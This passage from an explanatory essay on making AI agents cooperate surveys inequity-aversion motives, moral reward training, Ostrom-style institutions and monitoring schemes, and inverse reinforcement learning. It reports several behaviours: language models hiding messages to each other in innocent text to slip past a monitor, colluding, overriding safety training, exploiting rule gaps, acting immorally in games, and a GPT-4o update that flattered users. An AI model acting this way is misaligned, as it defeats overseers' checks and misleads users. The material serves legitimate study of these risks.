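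Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own idea. In a post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he called for AI systems whose architecture lets them act only towards objectives that people give them, subject to guardrails including submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he compared such fixed objectives to the drives of animals.

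The two guardrails, submission and empathy, can conflict. The woman still typing at two in the morning has asked for another reply, so submission is a reason to give her one and empathy is a reason to let her sleep. Tennant and colleagues recall an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot stands motionless while its human colleagues are in danger, because moving either way would bring it closer to breaking one of its laws. They also point out that the meaning of "harm" varies so much between settings that nobody has managed to define it for a robot that works in all of them.

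Guardrails and motives may also work differently in a clever system. Byrnes compares built-in social motives to a person's sincere wish to be a good friend, which she can pursue with all her intelligence, though he says people tend to picture them as rules an AI grudgingly obeys while it searches for loopholes. If designers could build in a sincere wish of this kind, the system would get better at friendship as it became more capable, whereas designers who rely on a fixed constraint have to hope they foresaw every case.

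### What the genome can specify

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, alignment researchers who developed an account of human values called shard theory, doubt that evolution specified those values in any detail. The genome can build a sensor for sugar on the tongue, but not one for "my friend has been cheated", because each person forms the concepts of friendship and cheating after birth, and the genome doesn't fix where in the brain they will form. They conclude that human values must come from simple rewards and a great deal of learning. If they are right about people, AI designers may not need to specify kindness either.

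In a more radical version of the argument, most human values come from language and culture. Hunger and thirst produce strong rewards, but they give little guidance to a person who is fed and housed. She relies instead on ideas about what one ought to do, which she learned mostly from other people's talk. Parents attach approval to words such as "good" and "fair", and that approval spreads to whatever the culture associates with those words. A model trained on human writing learns the same concepts. It may have an advantage, since its designers can leave out the hunger and status-seeking that make people act against their ideals.

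Both arguments still require a built-in reward. Turner and Pope need simple rewards to start learning from. The cultural account needs something that connects the concept of fairness to action, which its supporters regard as the most uncertain step for AI. It also assumes that a child finds approval rewarding, which is itself a social drive. Byrnes's few hundred lines of code aren't a detailed list of values either, so the dispute is mostly about how much of the reward has to be specifically social. Psychopaths are evidence for his view, since many of them hear the same moral talk as everybody else. But some brains may form weaker links between moral concepts and reward, so their example doesn't show what an AI designer would need to add.

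### A dislike of unequal outcomes

One social motive is simple enough to write down. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published a model of inequity aversion, in which people care about their own payoff but dislike being behind others and also dislike being ahead. For two players it is:

U = own payoff − α × (amount behind) − β × (amount ahead)

The number α sets how much an agent minds having less than the other, rather like envy, and β sets how much it minds having more, like guilt. In the restaurant game, an assistant that defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the other gets 0, so its utility is 3 − 3β. If both cooperate, they get 2 each, and with no inequality the assistant's utility is also 2. Cooperating is therefore a best reply to a cooperator when β is at least 1/3.

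Guilt does nothing for an assistant that faces a defector. If it cooperates, it gets 0 and falls behind by 3, for a utility of −3α. If it defects too, it gets 1. Defecting is better whatever the values of α and β, as long as neither is negative. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, the game looks like this to the two assistants:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −3, 1.5 |
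| **A defects** | 1.5, −3 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation is now a Nash equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, so the game has changed from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt. With these numbers, each assistant should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is at least 8 in 9, or about 89%. If α were 0, the threshold would be 2 in 3. The dislike of being behind therefore makes cooperation harder to start, although it also stops the assistant from letting a defector take everything from its user.

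### Guilt and envy in learning agents

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave this motive to agents that learned by trial and error in two video games. Five agents played at a time, each earning a point for every apple it ate. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river until no apples can grow, so an agent has to leave the orchard to clean it. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more uneaten apples nearby, and an area stripped bare never recovers. An agent could also give up one point to make another agent lose fifty.

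The researchers had to adapt the formula because agents in these games eat their apples at different times. They gave each agent a running total of everyone's recent rewards, with older rewards counting for less, and subtracted the penalties for inequality at every step. Agents without the added motive failed to cooperate well in either game.

In Cleanup, guilt helped. When all five agents were penalized for being ahead, two of them began cleaning steadily and the group collected far more apples. An agent that was ahead could reduce its penalty by cleaning, since this produced apples for the others. Envy didn't help, because fining an idle agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive to it.

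In Harvest, by contrast, guilt brought only a small improvement, but a single envious agent among the five was enough to preserve the orchard, because it fined those who took too much. The fines were so heavy that they cancelled much of the benefit. Besides the motive, this cooperation needed a mechanism, the ability to impose fines, which the designers had given to every agent.

Timing explains much of the effect. The harm from eating too many apples comes long after they are eaten, and learning algorithms are bad at connecting the two. The built-in penalty comes immediately, and when Hughes and colleagues delayed it, the benefit vanished. Their result is therefore good evidence that a social motive can help a learner with a problem that is hard to learn from experience alone.

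The guilty agents were easy to exploit, however, and cooperation in Cleanup depended on nearly all the agents having the guilt motive. A company that built guilt into its booking assistant would put its customers at a disadvantage unless its competitors did the same. The researchers also had to choose how strong to make each motive and how many agents to give it to, and the right choices differed between the games.

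### Moral rewards for language models

Language models start with much more knowledge of morality than those agents had, but they don't reliably act on it. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested models in repeated games with a moral side and found that none behaved morally throughout when doing so conflicted with its own interests. They were especially likely to behave immorally in the Prisoner's Dilemma and against opponents who behaved badly. These were models of 2025, and the results varied a lot between them.

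Developers can try to add the missing motive after pretraining. Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, generated example decisions from a moral utility function and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on them. A fairly small set of examples changed the model's choices substantially. But the model sometimes chose an action that didn't fit its stated belief about what the other player would do, so it had not fully learned the utility function behind the examples.

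Reinforcement learning can reward the conduct itself. Tennant and colleagues list several ways to turn a moral theory into a reward. Instead of rewarding the sum of everyone's payoffs, one method takes points from an agent that breaks a norm, such as cooperating with those who cooperate. In the restaurant game, an assistant gains one point by defecting against a cooperator, so a penalty of more than one point removes the temptation. Like guilt, this penalty doesn't require the assistant to cooperate with a defector.

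In 2024 the same group trained a language model with moral rewards, and the behaviour it learned carried over to similar games. *MoralReason* (2025) questions how general this learning was, because the training was long and the new games closely resembled the old ones. The model could have learned to cooperate in anything that looks like a payoff table without becoming more considerate in conversation.

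Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, tested whether the effects of moral training in a game carry over to situations less like the game. Three models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for moral rewards, then chose what to do in stories about matters such as bribery, loyalty and scarce medicine. Even without this training, the models mostly chose ethically when no one tried to dissuade them. The clearest benefit appeared in the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, which kept to ethical choices much more steadily when someone tried to talk it out of them. This suggests that a motive learned in a simple game can affect behaviour elsewhere.

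The same training lowered the large model's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no moral questions from 78% to 66.5%. Singh checked that the model's answers were still readable, so its judgements had changed. A built-in motive can thus make conduct steadier but moral judgement worse, at least as this test measures it.

The choice of what to reward also matters. In one version, another language model scored the quality of the trained model's moral reasoning. For a very small model, the scores hardly varied, so they provided little signal for choosing between actions, and Singh suspects that the model learned to use moral language without acting any better. The gap between language and behaviour seemed to narrow in larger models. But Singh hadn't checked the scoring model against human judgements, so even a large model might have been learning to write whatever the scorer rated highly.

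## The case for rules and institutions around the agents

A booking assistant with a built-in sense of guilt loses tables to one without it. Researchers who favour rules and institutions would change what the guiltless assistant can gain. They think lasting cooperation depends on the agents' situation as well as on what each agent has learned. They want designers to put explicit structure around the agents, such as rules, records of past conduct and penalties, with somebody to apply them. Much of their evidence comes from people who share water, fish and forests.

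### How communities keep a shared resource

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that each person sharing a resource gains by taking more, even though everyone loses when it collapses, and that only an outside authority can impose a solution. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had avoided this collapse, some of them for centuries. In her chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, eds., 2009), she reports that some users of a shared resource, though not all, work out rules for themselves. They make some sacrifices to follow these rules as long as they believe most others do, and they also make sacrifices to watch one another and punish offenders.

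This is hard to explain if people are selfish. A limit on fishing benefits every fisher, including those who did nothing to set it, so setting the limit is itself a social dilemma, and so is checking the nets. People too selfish to leave fish in the water should also be too selfish to attend meetings about the limit or confront a neighbour who breaks it.

*Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom's 2009 Nobel lecture, describes one of the first cases she studied, a groundwater basin on the California coast. Private water companies, city utilities, oil companies and other users had taken out more water than the basin could replace, and seawater was seeping in. The users met every month in a private water association, faced each other in court, and eventually asked the legislature and local citizens for a special district to replenish the basin.

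Ostrom later listed design principles that long-lasting arrangements tend to share. A basin like the Californian one helps to explain three of them, worded here as in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a table in the journal *Ecology and Society*. The first is monitoring by people who are users themselves or who answer to the users. Somebody has to read the meters on the wells and test the water for salt, because a utility that has cut its pumping will want to see that the oil company has done the same. The second is graduated sanctions, which depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. A utility that pumps too much in the week a pipeline bursts might get a warning, while a company that hides a well should expect a much heavier penalty. If every offence brought a ruinous fine, one accident could drive an honest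 member out of the agreement. The third is a quick, cheap and local way to settle disputes. A monthly meeting can deal with a faulty meter that might otherwise lead to a year of legal work.

According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the award, insiders monitor and enforce rules more effectively than outsiders do. Communication also reduces overuse. In laboratory versions of the problem, isolated and anonymous people take too much, but Ostrom found that they take less once they can communicate, even though what they say isn't binding.

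These findings are good evidence that rules and institutions matter, but weaker evidence that they could work without the social motives discussed in the previous section, because the people studied already had such motives. Many were willing to pay to punish a free-rider. In many one-off experiments cited in Ostrom's chapter in Ingram and Hong, people gave, on average, 40 to 60% of what would have been best for the group, although theory predicts that selfish players would give nothing. A designer who copies the rules of a fishing village into a market of software agents can't assume that any of the agents will enforce them.

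### What a reward leaves out

When two people make a contract, they can't list everything that might happen, and some of what they could list isn't worth writing down. Economists therefore call almost all real contracts incomplete. According to one account of alignment that draws on law and economics, reward functions are incomplete in the same way. The designer rewards the outcomes she thought of, and in other situations the system does whatever scores best.

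Suppose a diner asks a human assistant to get a table for four on Friday as cheaply as possible. The request doesn't rule out booking six tables under false names and cancelling five at the last minute. Most people wouldn't do this, because they know restaurants and employers would disapprove. In a dispute, a court might also read unwritten terms into the agreement, such as a duty to deal honestly. In this account, human contracts work because culture and law fill their gaps. A learner rewarded only for each confirmed table has no such unwritten terms to guide it.

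On this account, AI should be able to connect a short instruction to the law and custom behind it, as the human assistant does. The structure here lies outside the system, but the system has to learn it, and data can help a great deal with that. A language model trained on case law, etiquette columns and complaints from restaurant owners has already learned most of the unwritten terms. But that training doesn't give it an incentive to apply them when the reward favours booking six tables. It also can't learn terms that people haven't settled yet, such as how long an assistant may hold a table while its user decides.

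### When others respond

Training data also come from a world in which the new system didn't yet exist. Trivedi and colleagues call an approach to AI design "solipsistic" if it treats the world as fixed. It assumes that the system doesn't affect the process that generates its data, that conditions after release will match those in training, and that other agents will follow predictable patterns rather than change their plans. In Trivedi and colleagues' restaurant example, competing assistants make phantom bookings, the restaurants' systems overbook in response, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables even though every system did its job.

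They define the resulting gap as performance on historical data minus performance after release. As an example with invented figures, suppose old records suggest that holding a spare table raises a diner's chance of a seat from 80% to 95%. Once thousands of assistants hold spares, restaurants overbook and the chance drops to 70%. The gap is 25 points, and the chance of a seat is 10 points lower than before anyone held spares.

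Trivedi and colleagues also work out when better training makes the outcome worse. The full effect of a more aggressive strategy is its effect when everyone else's behaviour stays the same, plus the effect of how everyone responds. If one more spare table adds 5 points directly but the restaurants' response takes away 8, the diner loses 3 points overall. Old records show only the gain of 5, so training on more of them makes the developer more confident in a losing strategy.

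New records can mislead too. In another of their examples, junior radiologists who train with an AI system's annotations learn to spot what the system marks, while their senior colleagues lose practice at reading scans unaided. The doctors confirm the system's suggestions, and the system then learns from those confirmations. The hospital collects more data every year, but less and less of it provides an independent check on the system.

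Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very capable system couldn't reliably predict how others will respond to it, because no records exist of a world with that system in it, and people who know it is predicting them may change their behaviour. There are also too many possible combinations of responses to model unless the system treats the other agents as fixed, which is the mistake it was trying to avoid. They point to financial markets, where decades of better modelling haven't produced reliable long-range forecasts because traders exploit any pattern until it disappears. They also argue that even a system that foresaw every response would have no right to impose the result, since people in open societies expect to be able to challenge decisions that affect them.

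The mathematical argument is narrower than the claims made around it. It assumes that other agents will respond in ways that hurt the system, which is likely when the system exploits them. But they can also respond in ways that help it. If an assistant always releases tables promptly when it no longer needs them, restaurants may come to trust it and hold tables for it, so old records would underestimate how well it will do.

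Much of the argument also concerns stale data, which a developer could address by retraining the assistant on what happened after release or training it against simulated restaurants that learn. Trivedi and colleagues themselves want developers to test systems against counterparts that adapt. But fresh data can't ensure a good outcome. Many social situations have several stable outcomes, and assistants and restaurants that keep adjusting to each other may settle into one where everybody overbooks. Each would then be well adapted to a bad arrangement that none could improve alone.

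### Putting the rules outside the model

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that capable models can acquire goals their developers didn't intend and override their safety training when it conflicts with those goals. They also think that models that behave well alone may learn to collude when they interact. They therefore propose putting the constraints in a public structure outside the model, where they apply regardless of the model's goals.

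They follow the format for rules in a grammar of institutions that Ostrom developed with Sue Crawford. A full rule specifies who it applies to, what they must, may or must not do, under what conditions, and what happens if they break it. "Booking assistants must not hold spare tables on Friday evenings" lacks the last part, so in this grammar it is a norm. Adding "or the platform will suspend them for a week" makes it a rule. Pierucci and colleagues argue that training and prompting can produce only norms, which an agent follows as long as its dispositions happen to favour them.

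In this design, a public document called the manifest sets out the rules in machine-readable form. A diagram called the governance graph shows the standings an agent can have and what moves it between them. An agent might go from active to warned, then to fined, then to suspended, and regain its standing through good conduct. A program called the Oracle checks public records of the agents' actions against the manifest, and another called the Controller applies the penalties. A log records every step, so a regulator can check how the institution works without seeing inside any company's model.

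The several levels resemble Ostrom's graduated sanctions. Pierucci and colleagues warn that if an agent can only be active or suspended, cautious agents may avoid legitimate competition, while aggressive ones accept an occasional suspension without changing their behavior.

They subtract the sanction from an agent's payoff and show that if the sanction exceeds the most anyone could gain by breaking the rule, the best outcome for the group becomes a Nash equilibrium. If the Oracle catches every offence in the restaurant game, any fine above one point is enough, as with the moral penalty in the previous section. If it catches one in four, the fine has to exceed four points to deter as well. A fine that large does real damage when the Oracle wrongly penalises an agent, such as an assistant that booked two tables because its user had invited eleven guests.

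Pierucci and colleagues also claim that their scheme scales better. Checking every pair among 1,000 agents for bad interactions means checking 499,500 pairs, while under their scheme designers verify the rules once and then monitor 1,000 agents. But this works only if violations show up in public records, which are all the Oracle reads, and Pierucci and colleagues themselves warn that language models can hide messages to each other in innocent-looking text. Trivedi and colleagues warn of a related problem with existing law, where a capable system can study the rules and find gaps faster than regulators close them. A published manifest would make such gaps easier to find.

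The proposal also departs from Ostrom's work. Pierucci and colleagues cite it as evidence that the same principles govern fisheries, forests and digital commons, but they leave out the conscience, emotion and concern for reputation that support human institutions, because they doubt that AI systems have reliable equivalents. The scheme therefore assumes nothing about the agents' character, but it depends entirely on detection and penalties. The resource users Ostrom studied could also change rules that didn't fit, and she notes that the destruction of ecosystems sometimes increased when conservation policies imposed central institutions on indigenous peoples. Pierucci and colleagues accept that they have moved the alignment problem from designing agents to designing institutions, and that the best design will differ between domains. A companion experiment tests one design in a simulated market.

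They still want to use data. They suggest letting agents interact under well-designed rules, recording what the agents do, and training new models to copy it. The institution would then constrain the agents and also provide better examples to learn from.

### What more data could fix

People who argue for institutions often treat three different claims as one: that individually aligned agents can still produce bad group outcomes, that training can't foresee every case, and that incentives will select against kind agents. More data would help with some of these problems much more than others.

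The plainest statement of the claim about group outcomes is a workshop poster by Huang, Truong and colleagues, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*. They point out that AI agents already share computing power, code and databases, which can be overused just as a shared pasture can. For example, each assistant might reasonably ask for a little more computing time for its own user until nobody's work gets finished.

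Whether data could prevent this depends on the cause. If two agents keep editing the same file because each expects the other to wait, experience of working together may be all they need. Pierucci and colleagues call this miscoordination and expect shared standards to reduce it. They treat conflict and collusion as different problems, because in those cases the agents are getting what they want. As in the restaurant game, assistants that understand each other better still gain by defecting.

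A defender of training could reply that these assistants weren't fully aligned, since a properly aligned one would consider everybody's evening. An assistant built to maximise the sum of all payoffs would do that. But a diner may not want to pay for an assistant that gives her table away, and somebody would still have to decide how much each diner's evening counts.

More data does most to weaken the argument that training can't cover every case. Each new situation added to the data is one more the system can learn from, and a learner that generalises well will also handle many that nobody recorded. Data can't cover situations that arise only because the system was released, or questions on which people haven't agreed. But written rules have the same limits, because the people who draft a manifest can't foresee every case. So the argument gives little reason to prefer rules to training. It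 better supports giving someone the authority to decide new cases and revise the rules, as a court or a monthly meeting of water users does.

The claim about selection doesn't depend on agents being ignorant. Suppose that 90% of booking assistants always cooperate, the rest always defect, and they meet at random in the restaurant game. Cooperators earn 1.8 on average and defectors 2.8. If companies copy each type in proportion to its earnings, the cooperators' share falls to about 85% after one round and 78% after two. Better data about diners wouldn't stop the decline, because cooperators lose by cooperating with defectors.

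Some people expect competition to favour cooperative systems instead, since users and regulators will drop systems that nobody can trust. Trivedi and colleagues agree that selection can produce cooperation, but only where partners meet repeatedly and can recognise each other, and where reputations and punishment can take effect before too much damage occurs. They think AI agents often don't meet these conditions, because many interactions are anonymous and a company can retrain a system or deploy it through a shell that hides who is responsible. A kind agent could learn from data whom to avoid, but only if it can identify the agents it deals with.

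Researchers in cooperative AI therefore look for mechanisms that work even among selfish agents. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, argues that the operator of an open platform can't assume that every agent has had the same moral training, or that this training will survive strong pressure to earn more. He and his colleagues compare four mechanisms: repeated meetings, reputation, contracts that transfer payoffs between agents, and mediators that act for the agents who delegate to them. They prove that if every player strictly prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium, each mechanism can make that outcome stable. In the restaurant game, both assistants prefer 2 points each to 1 point each, so any of the four could support cooperation. The proof doesn't guarantee that real agents will find or choose the cooperative outcome.

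It also covers only the agents in the game. Tewolde warns that the same mechanisms could help agents collude at other people's expense. For example, two assistants with an enforceable contract might stop holding spare tables against each other and agree to split every table in town between their own users, leaving none for anyone who books by phone.

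## Whether behaviour reveals what people want and need

Contracts and fines can make cooperation worthwhile only if their designer has some idea of what the parties want. In the restaurant game, we could read this off the payoff table. A real assistant has no such table, so it must infer from its user's behaviour how much she minds eating at nine instead of eight, or whether she wants to go out at all.

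Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for inferring what people want from their behaviour. It starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Economists have long done much the same with records of workers' choices between job offers and doctors' choices between treatments. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, shows that the two fields have been using the same model under different names. Inferring a goal, rather than copying behaviour, also lets a program improve on what it observes. A program that copies a mediocre chess player will play mediocre chess, but one that infers the player is trying to win can look for better moves.

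But to infer the player's goal, the program needs a model of how his goals lead to his moves, including his blunders. Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose an option more often the more they value it, but sometimes choose a worse one.

### A man who smokes

Suppose a man smokes on 70% of the occasions when he could. If he is noisily rational, the chance that he smokes on any occasion is:

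P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × Δ))

Here Δ is how much more he values smoking than not smoking, and β is how reliably his choices follow his values. If β is 0, he chooses at random. If it is large, he nearly always does what he values more, and if it is negative, he tends to do what he values less. Setting P to 0.7 gives βΔ = 0.85, and many pairs of β and Δ have that product.

| The smoker | β | Δ | Chance that he smokes |
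|---|---|---|---|
| Strong wish to smoke, pursued badly | 0.17 | 5 | 70% |
| Weak wish to smoke, pursued well | 5 | 0.17 | 70% |
| Wish not to smoke, pursued perversely | −1 | −0.85 | 70% |

Watching him for another ten years would give a more exact figure than 0.85, but it wouldn't separate the two factors behind it. An assistant needs to tell them apart, because it should perhaps remind the first man to buy cigarettes and help the last one quit. The last man is a realistic case, since many smokers say they want to stop.

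### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the same problem affects everything a person does. They describe a person as a set of goals plus a planner, which is whatever turns those goals into behaviour, including biases and forgetfulness. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. Even then, any set of goals fits the behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the goals and produces that behaviour anyway. Whatever a system then does on the person's behalf, some set of goals consistent with everything it knows would make the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss.

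Scientists who face many explanations for the same facts usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write the explanation out. By this measure, some absurd explanations of the smoker do very well:

- He wants nothing at all, and behaves as he does anyway.
- He wants to do exactly what he does at every moment, so he has never made a mistake.
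- He wants the opposite of what he does at every moment, and always makes the worst choice available.

Each of these adds only a few lines to a description of his behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter than that description. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because a full account of a person's planner would have to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that sensible explanations are more complicated than absurd ones.

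Another part of their argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse all the goals in any sensible account of the smoker, and reverse his planner so that it works against the new goals, his behaviour stays the same and the program grows by little more than two minus signs. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Looking inside the person's head wouldn't necessarily help either. Armstrong imagines a machine that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then keeps pressing another. Even knowing its whole program, we could describe pressing the switch as brain surgery that forces the machine to act against its wishes, as a release from tiresome social obligations, or as a change in what it enjoys.

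Readers of Armstrong's post objected that obvious assumptions would rule out the absurd theories. If a man picks up a knife in his kitchen and makes a sandwich, we can safely reject any theory on which he wanted to stab himself. One reader proposed requiring that the planner be good at achieving the goals. Armstrong replied that each example like the sandwich excludes some theories but leaves a vast number, and that anyone who keeps adding examples until only the right theory remains has effectively written the answer by hand. Assuming that people are good at getting what they want can also mislead a system. If people were unknowingly making the future worse, the system might conclude that they wanted a worse future.

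Rohin Shah, who introduced the post, noted that the proof concerns one measure of simplicity and doesn't clearly extend to the methods machine learning uses to favour simple models, though he thought it suggestive. Armstrong wants to find assumptions that would make inverse reinforcement learning work, not abandon it. A preference for explanations built from natural abstractions could be one such assumption.

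### How much an assumption helps

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what an observer can learn by assuming a particular way of choosing. If a person really is noisily rational, her behaviour is enough to rank every possible plan by her own goals, as long as her circumstances stay the same. The observer can even be wrong about β, provided the assumed and true values are both positive. But in the smoker's case, a positive β means that Δ must be positive too, so he wants to smoke. An observer who assumes a positive β has therefore ruled out, without evidence, that he wants to quit.

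If we assume that people are perfectly rational, we can learn less from their behaviour, because someone who always takes the best option never shows how she would rank the others. Occasional mistakes reveal this ranking, since she chooses slightly worse options more often than much worse ones.

Behaviour remains ambiguous even when the observer is right about how people choose. Kang explains that behaviour shows which action someone prefers at a given moment, but doesn't directly show how much of the appeal is immediate and how much comes from what happens next. For example, a woman might take the six o'clock train, her only way home, every evening. Being home might be worth 10 to her and the ride nothing, or the ride might be worth 3 and being home 7. Both add up to 10, so both predict that she will board. The two explanations make different predictions only on an evening when a fault sends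 every train back to where it started, because a woman who enjoys the ride might go anyway.

Economists deal with this by fixing the value of one action in each situation beforehand. If we knew the train ride was worth nothing in itself, for example, being home would have to be worth 10. A well-known study of bus maintenance took the cost of a new engine as given and inferred the other values from decisions about when to replace engines. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the fixed value is wrong, the model can still fit past behaviour perfectly but mispredict what people do when conditions change.

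More varied data can sometimes replace this assumption. The same paper reports a 2021 proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments determines her rewards up to a constant. An observer would need evidence like the evening of the faulty trains. Skalse and Abate show that without such evidence, a reward learned in one environment isn't guaranteed to lead to good decisions in another, even if the change is very small. The guarantee also fails if the observer is slightly wrong about how much less the person values later rewards than immediate ones. The inference may still succeed, but a designer can't assume that a nearly correct model of people will yield nearly correct goals.

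Variety removes much less of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, since a man who works against his own goals might do so everywhere. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a more ordinary case, a user with confirmation bias who learns more from feedback he likes than from feedback he doesn't. To someone who only watches him, he can look exactly like an unbiased user whose environment offers rewards on a different scale. More data wouldn't average out a lasting bias like this, though researchers who study learning from imperfect people often assume that mistakes are temporary and will average out.

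### What people say about their own wants

The smoker could tell us whether he wants to quit. People often write about cigarettes they regret, marriages they should have left and evenings they wish had gone on longer, and language models are trained on an enormous amount of this writing. One of Armstrong's readers similarly suggested that a person, unlike the machine with the buttons, can look at a description of her own values and say whether she agrees with it.

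The impossibility result also covers speech, because speaking is a kind of behaviour. A man who tells his doctor that he wants to quit smoking may mean it, or he may want the doctor to change the subject. A system that gives his words more weight than his smoking relies on the assumption that people are sincere in such conversations.

However, Armstrong and Mindermann also give the best reason to expect this approach to work. People constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Observed behaviour and a preference for simple explanations can't produce that agreement, so people must share further assumptions about which goals are plausible and which ways of pursuing them are sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People rely on them whenever they write about each other, so a model that learns to predict how a novelist explains a relapse,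 or what a friend advises afterwards, will probably pick up many of them.

This moves the assumptions into the data, but they are still needed. Those who favour learning from data do gain something, because nobody has to list every human bias by hand. The model can learn what most people would conclude about the smoker, but somebody has to decide that the assistant should act on that conclusion rather than on his record of purchases. A shop with equally good data could decide instead to train a model to predict his next cigarette purchase.

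The text is also less helpful where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite research in which people described their own values differently when the order of the questions changed. A model trained on all these judgements would learn that they differ, but not which to follow.

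*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) does the same openly. It accepts that behaviour alone can't determine goals, and proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose goals are already clear, so that a system can learn how behaviour relates to goals. This is fairly easy for driving, because we can assume that drivers don't want to hit things. For smoking, the researchers would first have to know which smokers really want to quit, which is what they hoped to learn from the system.

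### Learning altruism from a cooking game

Despite these limits, the method can produce useful results when researchers supply suitable assumptions. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tested whether a system could learn how altruistic a group of people is from the way they play a game. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each player ran one side of a kitchen and had a minute to deliver as many onion soups as possible. The cook on the other side, secretly a computer program, had to walk much further for onions. The player could help by leaving an onion on a counter between them, but this took time away from making soup.

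In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues then used inverse reinforcement learning to learn a separate reward function for each group from 2,958 short recordings of that round. Each recording began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it in a pot or gave it away. On a scale where an onion in one's own pot was worth 1, an onion in the other cook's hands was worth 0.27 in the Latino players' reward function and 0.08 in the White players'.

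These reward functions preserved the difference between the groups in six new kitchen layouts, where a system that only copied the players' movements would have failed. The researchers also used the values learned from each group in a task about money, in which an agent with a good income could give some of it to a poorer one. The agent with the values learned from Latino players donated more often.

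The success depended on a lot of explicit structure. The researchers chose the features that the reward function could use, including whether the other cook had an onion, and they decided by hand that onions in the game corresponded to money in the donation task. They never checked whether people from the two groups would donate as the agents did. The groups also differed in more than culture. About 78% of the White players were women, compared with 52% of the Latino players, and the researchers mention gender as another influence on how people played. Some of what the system learned as culture may therefore reflect gender or other differences between the groups.

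In the second round, the players swapped sides, and the program helped a random half of them. Those players shared significantly more in the third round than they had in the first, while the others hardly changed. The reward functions came from first-round play only and had no feature for whether the other cook had helped before, so they could describe how generous a group was at the start but could not represent returning a favour.

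### Predicting what one person will choose

An assistant serves a particular person, so data on her group's average behaviour isn't enough. Researchers have tried to build "digital twins", language models that answer as a specific person would, given some information about her. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested such models on personality questionnaires and found that a low average error can be misleading. If most people score near 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, a model that always guesses 3 will usually be close, even though it can't distinguish one person from another. Many of the models' answers did stay near the population average or the models' own defaults. GPT-4, now an old model, was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits.

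Choices also seem hard to predict. In one study in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), digital twins correctly predicted fewer than 60% of individual people's choices. The twins also didn't reproduce the attraction effect that the people showed, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. A system would need to know about such regular quirks to work backwards from people's choices to their goals.

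Training a model to be helpful can make this worse. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a pretrained model and a version its developer had further trained on human preferences, on how well they predicted more than 10,000 decisions people had made in bargaining, persuasion and other games with several rounds. The pretrained models won these comparisons by nearly 10 to 1. The versions trained on preferences did better in one-shot textbook games, choices between lotteries and the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that preference training pushes a model towards what people ought to choose in theory. This helps it predict behaviour until the players have a history and start to return favours and take revenge.

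Models also miss a lot when they watch people instead of reading about them. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tested whether Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could identify the preferences behind demonstrations of household tasks. The model was right about 63% of the time for preferences between options and 52% for preferences about sequences of actions. When someone washed fruit before cutting it, the model often left out the washing, which took only a moment on screen. Better models may well close such gaps, since the demonstrations contained the answer. Still, a perfect score in any of these tests would show only that a system can predict what people choose or how they describe themselves. The smoker's twin, for example, could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about whether he wants to quit.

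### When approval and benefit came apart

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

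The model had looked good in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company later said it would block a release over concerns like these even when the measurements looked good.

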